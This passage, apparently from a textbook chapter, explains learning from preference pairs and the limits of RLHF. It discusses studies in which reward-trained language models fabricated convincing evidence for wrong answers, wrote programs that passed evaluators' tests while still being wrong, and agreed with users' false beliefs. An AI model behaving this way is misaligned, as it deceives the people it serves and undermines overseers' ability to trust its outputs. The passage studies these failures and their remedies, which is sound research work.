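In each pair that Li and colleagues study, exactly one item is guaranteed to be correct, though the learner doesn't know which. Preferences don't come with this guarantee.

If two candidate sets have no items in common, every pair may fit both. For example, the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both the even numbers and the odd numbers, so the learner can't even generate valid numbers.

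Li and colleagues derive an exact condition for learning from such pairs when at most *k* of them are false. If neither of two candidate sets contains the other, the two must together cover all items and share at least 2*k* + 1. The even and odd numbers have no members in common, so they fail this condition even when *k* is 0. Two sets that each lack a different single number share infinitely many items and meet it for every *k*. If one set contains the other, the two must meet a stronger version of Angluin's tell-tale condition.

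This is why pairs can be more robust than positive examples, where a single wrong number can make identification impossible. Suppose exactly one number is missing, and the learner sees the pairs {3, 1}, {3, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {3, 6}, one of which is false. The number 3 is absent from one pair, 1 and 4 are absent from four each, and the others are absent from five each. The learner guesses 3 because it is absent from the fewest pairs, and further true pairs only widen the gap.

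This robustness fails if the number of false pairs can grow without bound, however slowly, because an adversary can then make any two candidate sets indistinguishable. Human raters keep making mistakes as long as they keep rating, though not necessarily where an adversary would place them.

A preference pair shows which item is better, so Li and colleagues treat "*x* is better than *y*" as a different signal. If a rater never preferred an incorrect number to a correct one, the single comparison "2 over 1" would identify the even numbers in the example above. But a preference doesn't guarantee that the two items differ in correctness, so the results on robustness don't extend to RLHF. A pair that is guaranteed to differ in correctness, and that shows which item is better, is a positive example and a negative example. Di and colleagues' pairs of right and wrong solutions came close to this,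 because the final answers had been checked against an answer key.

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

Raters sometimes prefer a false answer to a true one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that raters may favour longer answers because these look more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Random mistakes do limited harm. If raters would choose the right answer 90% of the time but click the wrong button on 10% of pairs, the right answer's recorded share falls to 82%, and it still scores higher. In Gold's setting, by contrast, one wrong label can permanently eliminate the true language. Mistakes that most raters share do more harm, because the reward model learns them as preferences and the language model is then trained to satisfy them.

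In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

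The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they imitated a hurried human by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed after training.

| Task and reward | Outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
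|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The trained models gave more convincing made-up evidence for wrong answers, and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed every test evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

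Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories. Training could therefore reward only arguments that sounded right, whether or not the answers were correct.

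They reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full context. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full context, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore best read as an example of what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, and are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

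Shapira and colleagues have since studied a narrower failure, *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters, for or against agreement, into a large change in how often the model agrees. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. By the formula for the new probabilities, agreement rises to 27% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 5. If raters instead prefer correction in 60% of comparisons, agreement falls to 3% when β is 5.

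Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.5, while 99 out of 100 agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other, which is exceptionally charming, has a reward of 4. Corrections have a higher average reward, and with β = 1 agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With β = 2 it instead rises to 74%, almost entirely because of the charming answer.

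Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

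### Better-informed raters and critics

Defenders of RLHF can reply that these are faults of particular raters, and that experts or critics would catch more errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers agreed poorly with experts (a median score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement) and gave more generous ratings. This suggests that expertise matters, but the task was to judge empathy, so the study doesn't show how much experts would reduce factual errors.

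The information available to a judge may matter as much as who the judge is. The stories in the reading experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes, so even an expert would have had to guess at times. Chandna and colleagues' rerun also suggests this, since adding the missing context produced most of the gain in accuracy.

Critics are models that point out possible errors to a person. Huang and colleagues' work on proofs gives them some support, because GPT-5 found critical errors that expert graders had missed. But a critic's objection is useful only if the person can confirm it, and most objections from a weaker model in the same study were nonsense. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on such aids had not tested them on the subtle, misleading errors that optimisation tends to produce.

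*JuICE* (2026) uses both people and critics to build a dataset of cultural and linguistic mistakes. Two language models mark errors that annotators may have missed, and an error enters the dataset only if every person who checks it agrees. This keeps out false alarms, but it also drops real errors that any checker fails to recognise even after a model has marked them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest, as a conjecture, that raters should not judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who shares the misconception in a prompt will tend to prefer agreement. Their other remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example where raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, a penalty of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, keeps agreement at its original 20%. But the penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to provide correctness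 labels for users' beliefs.
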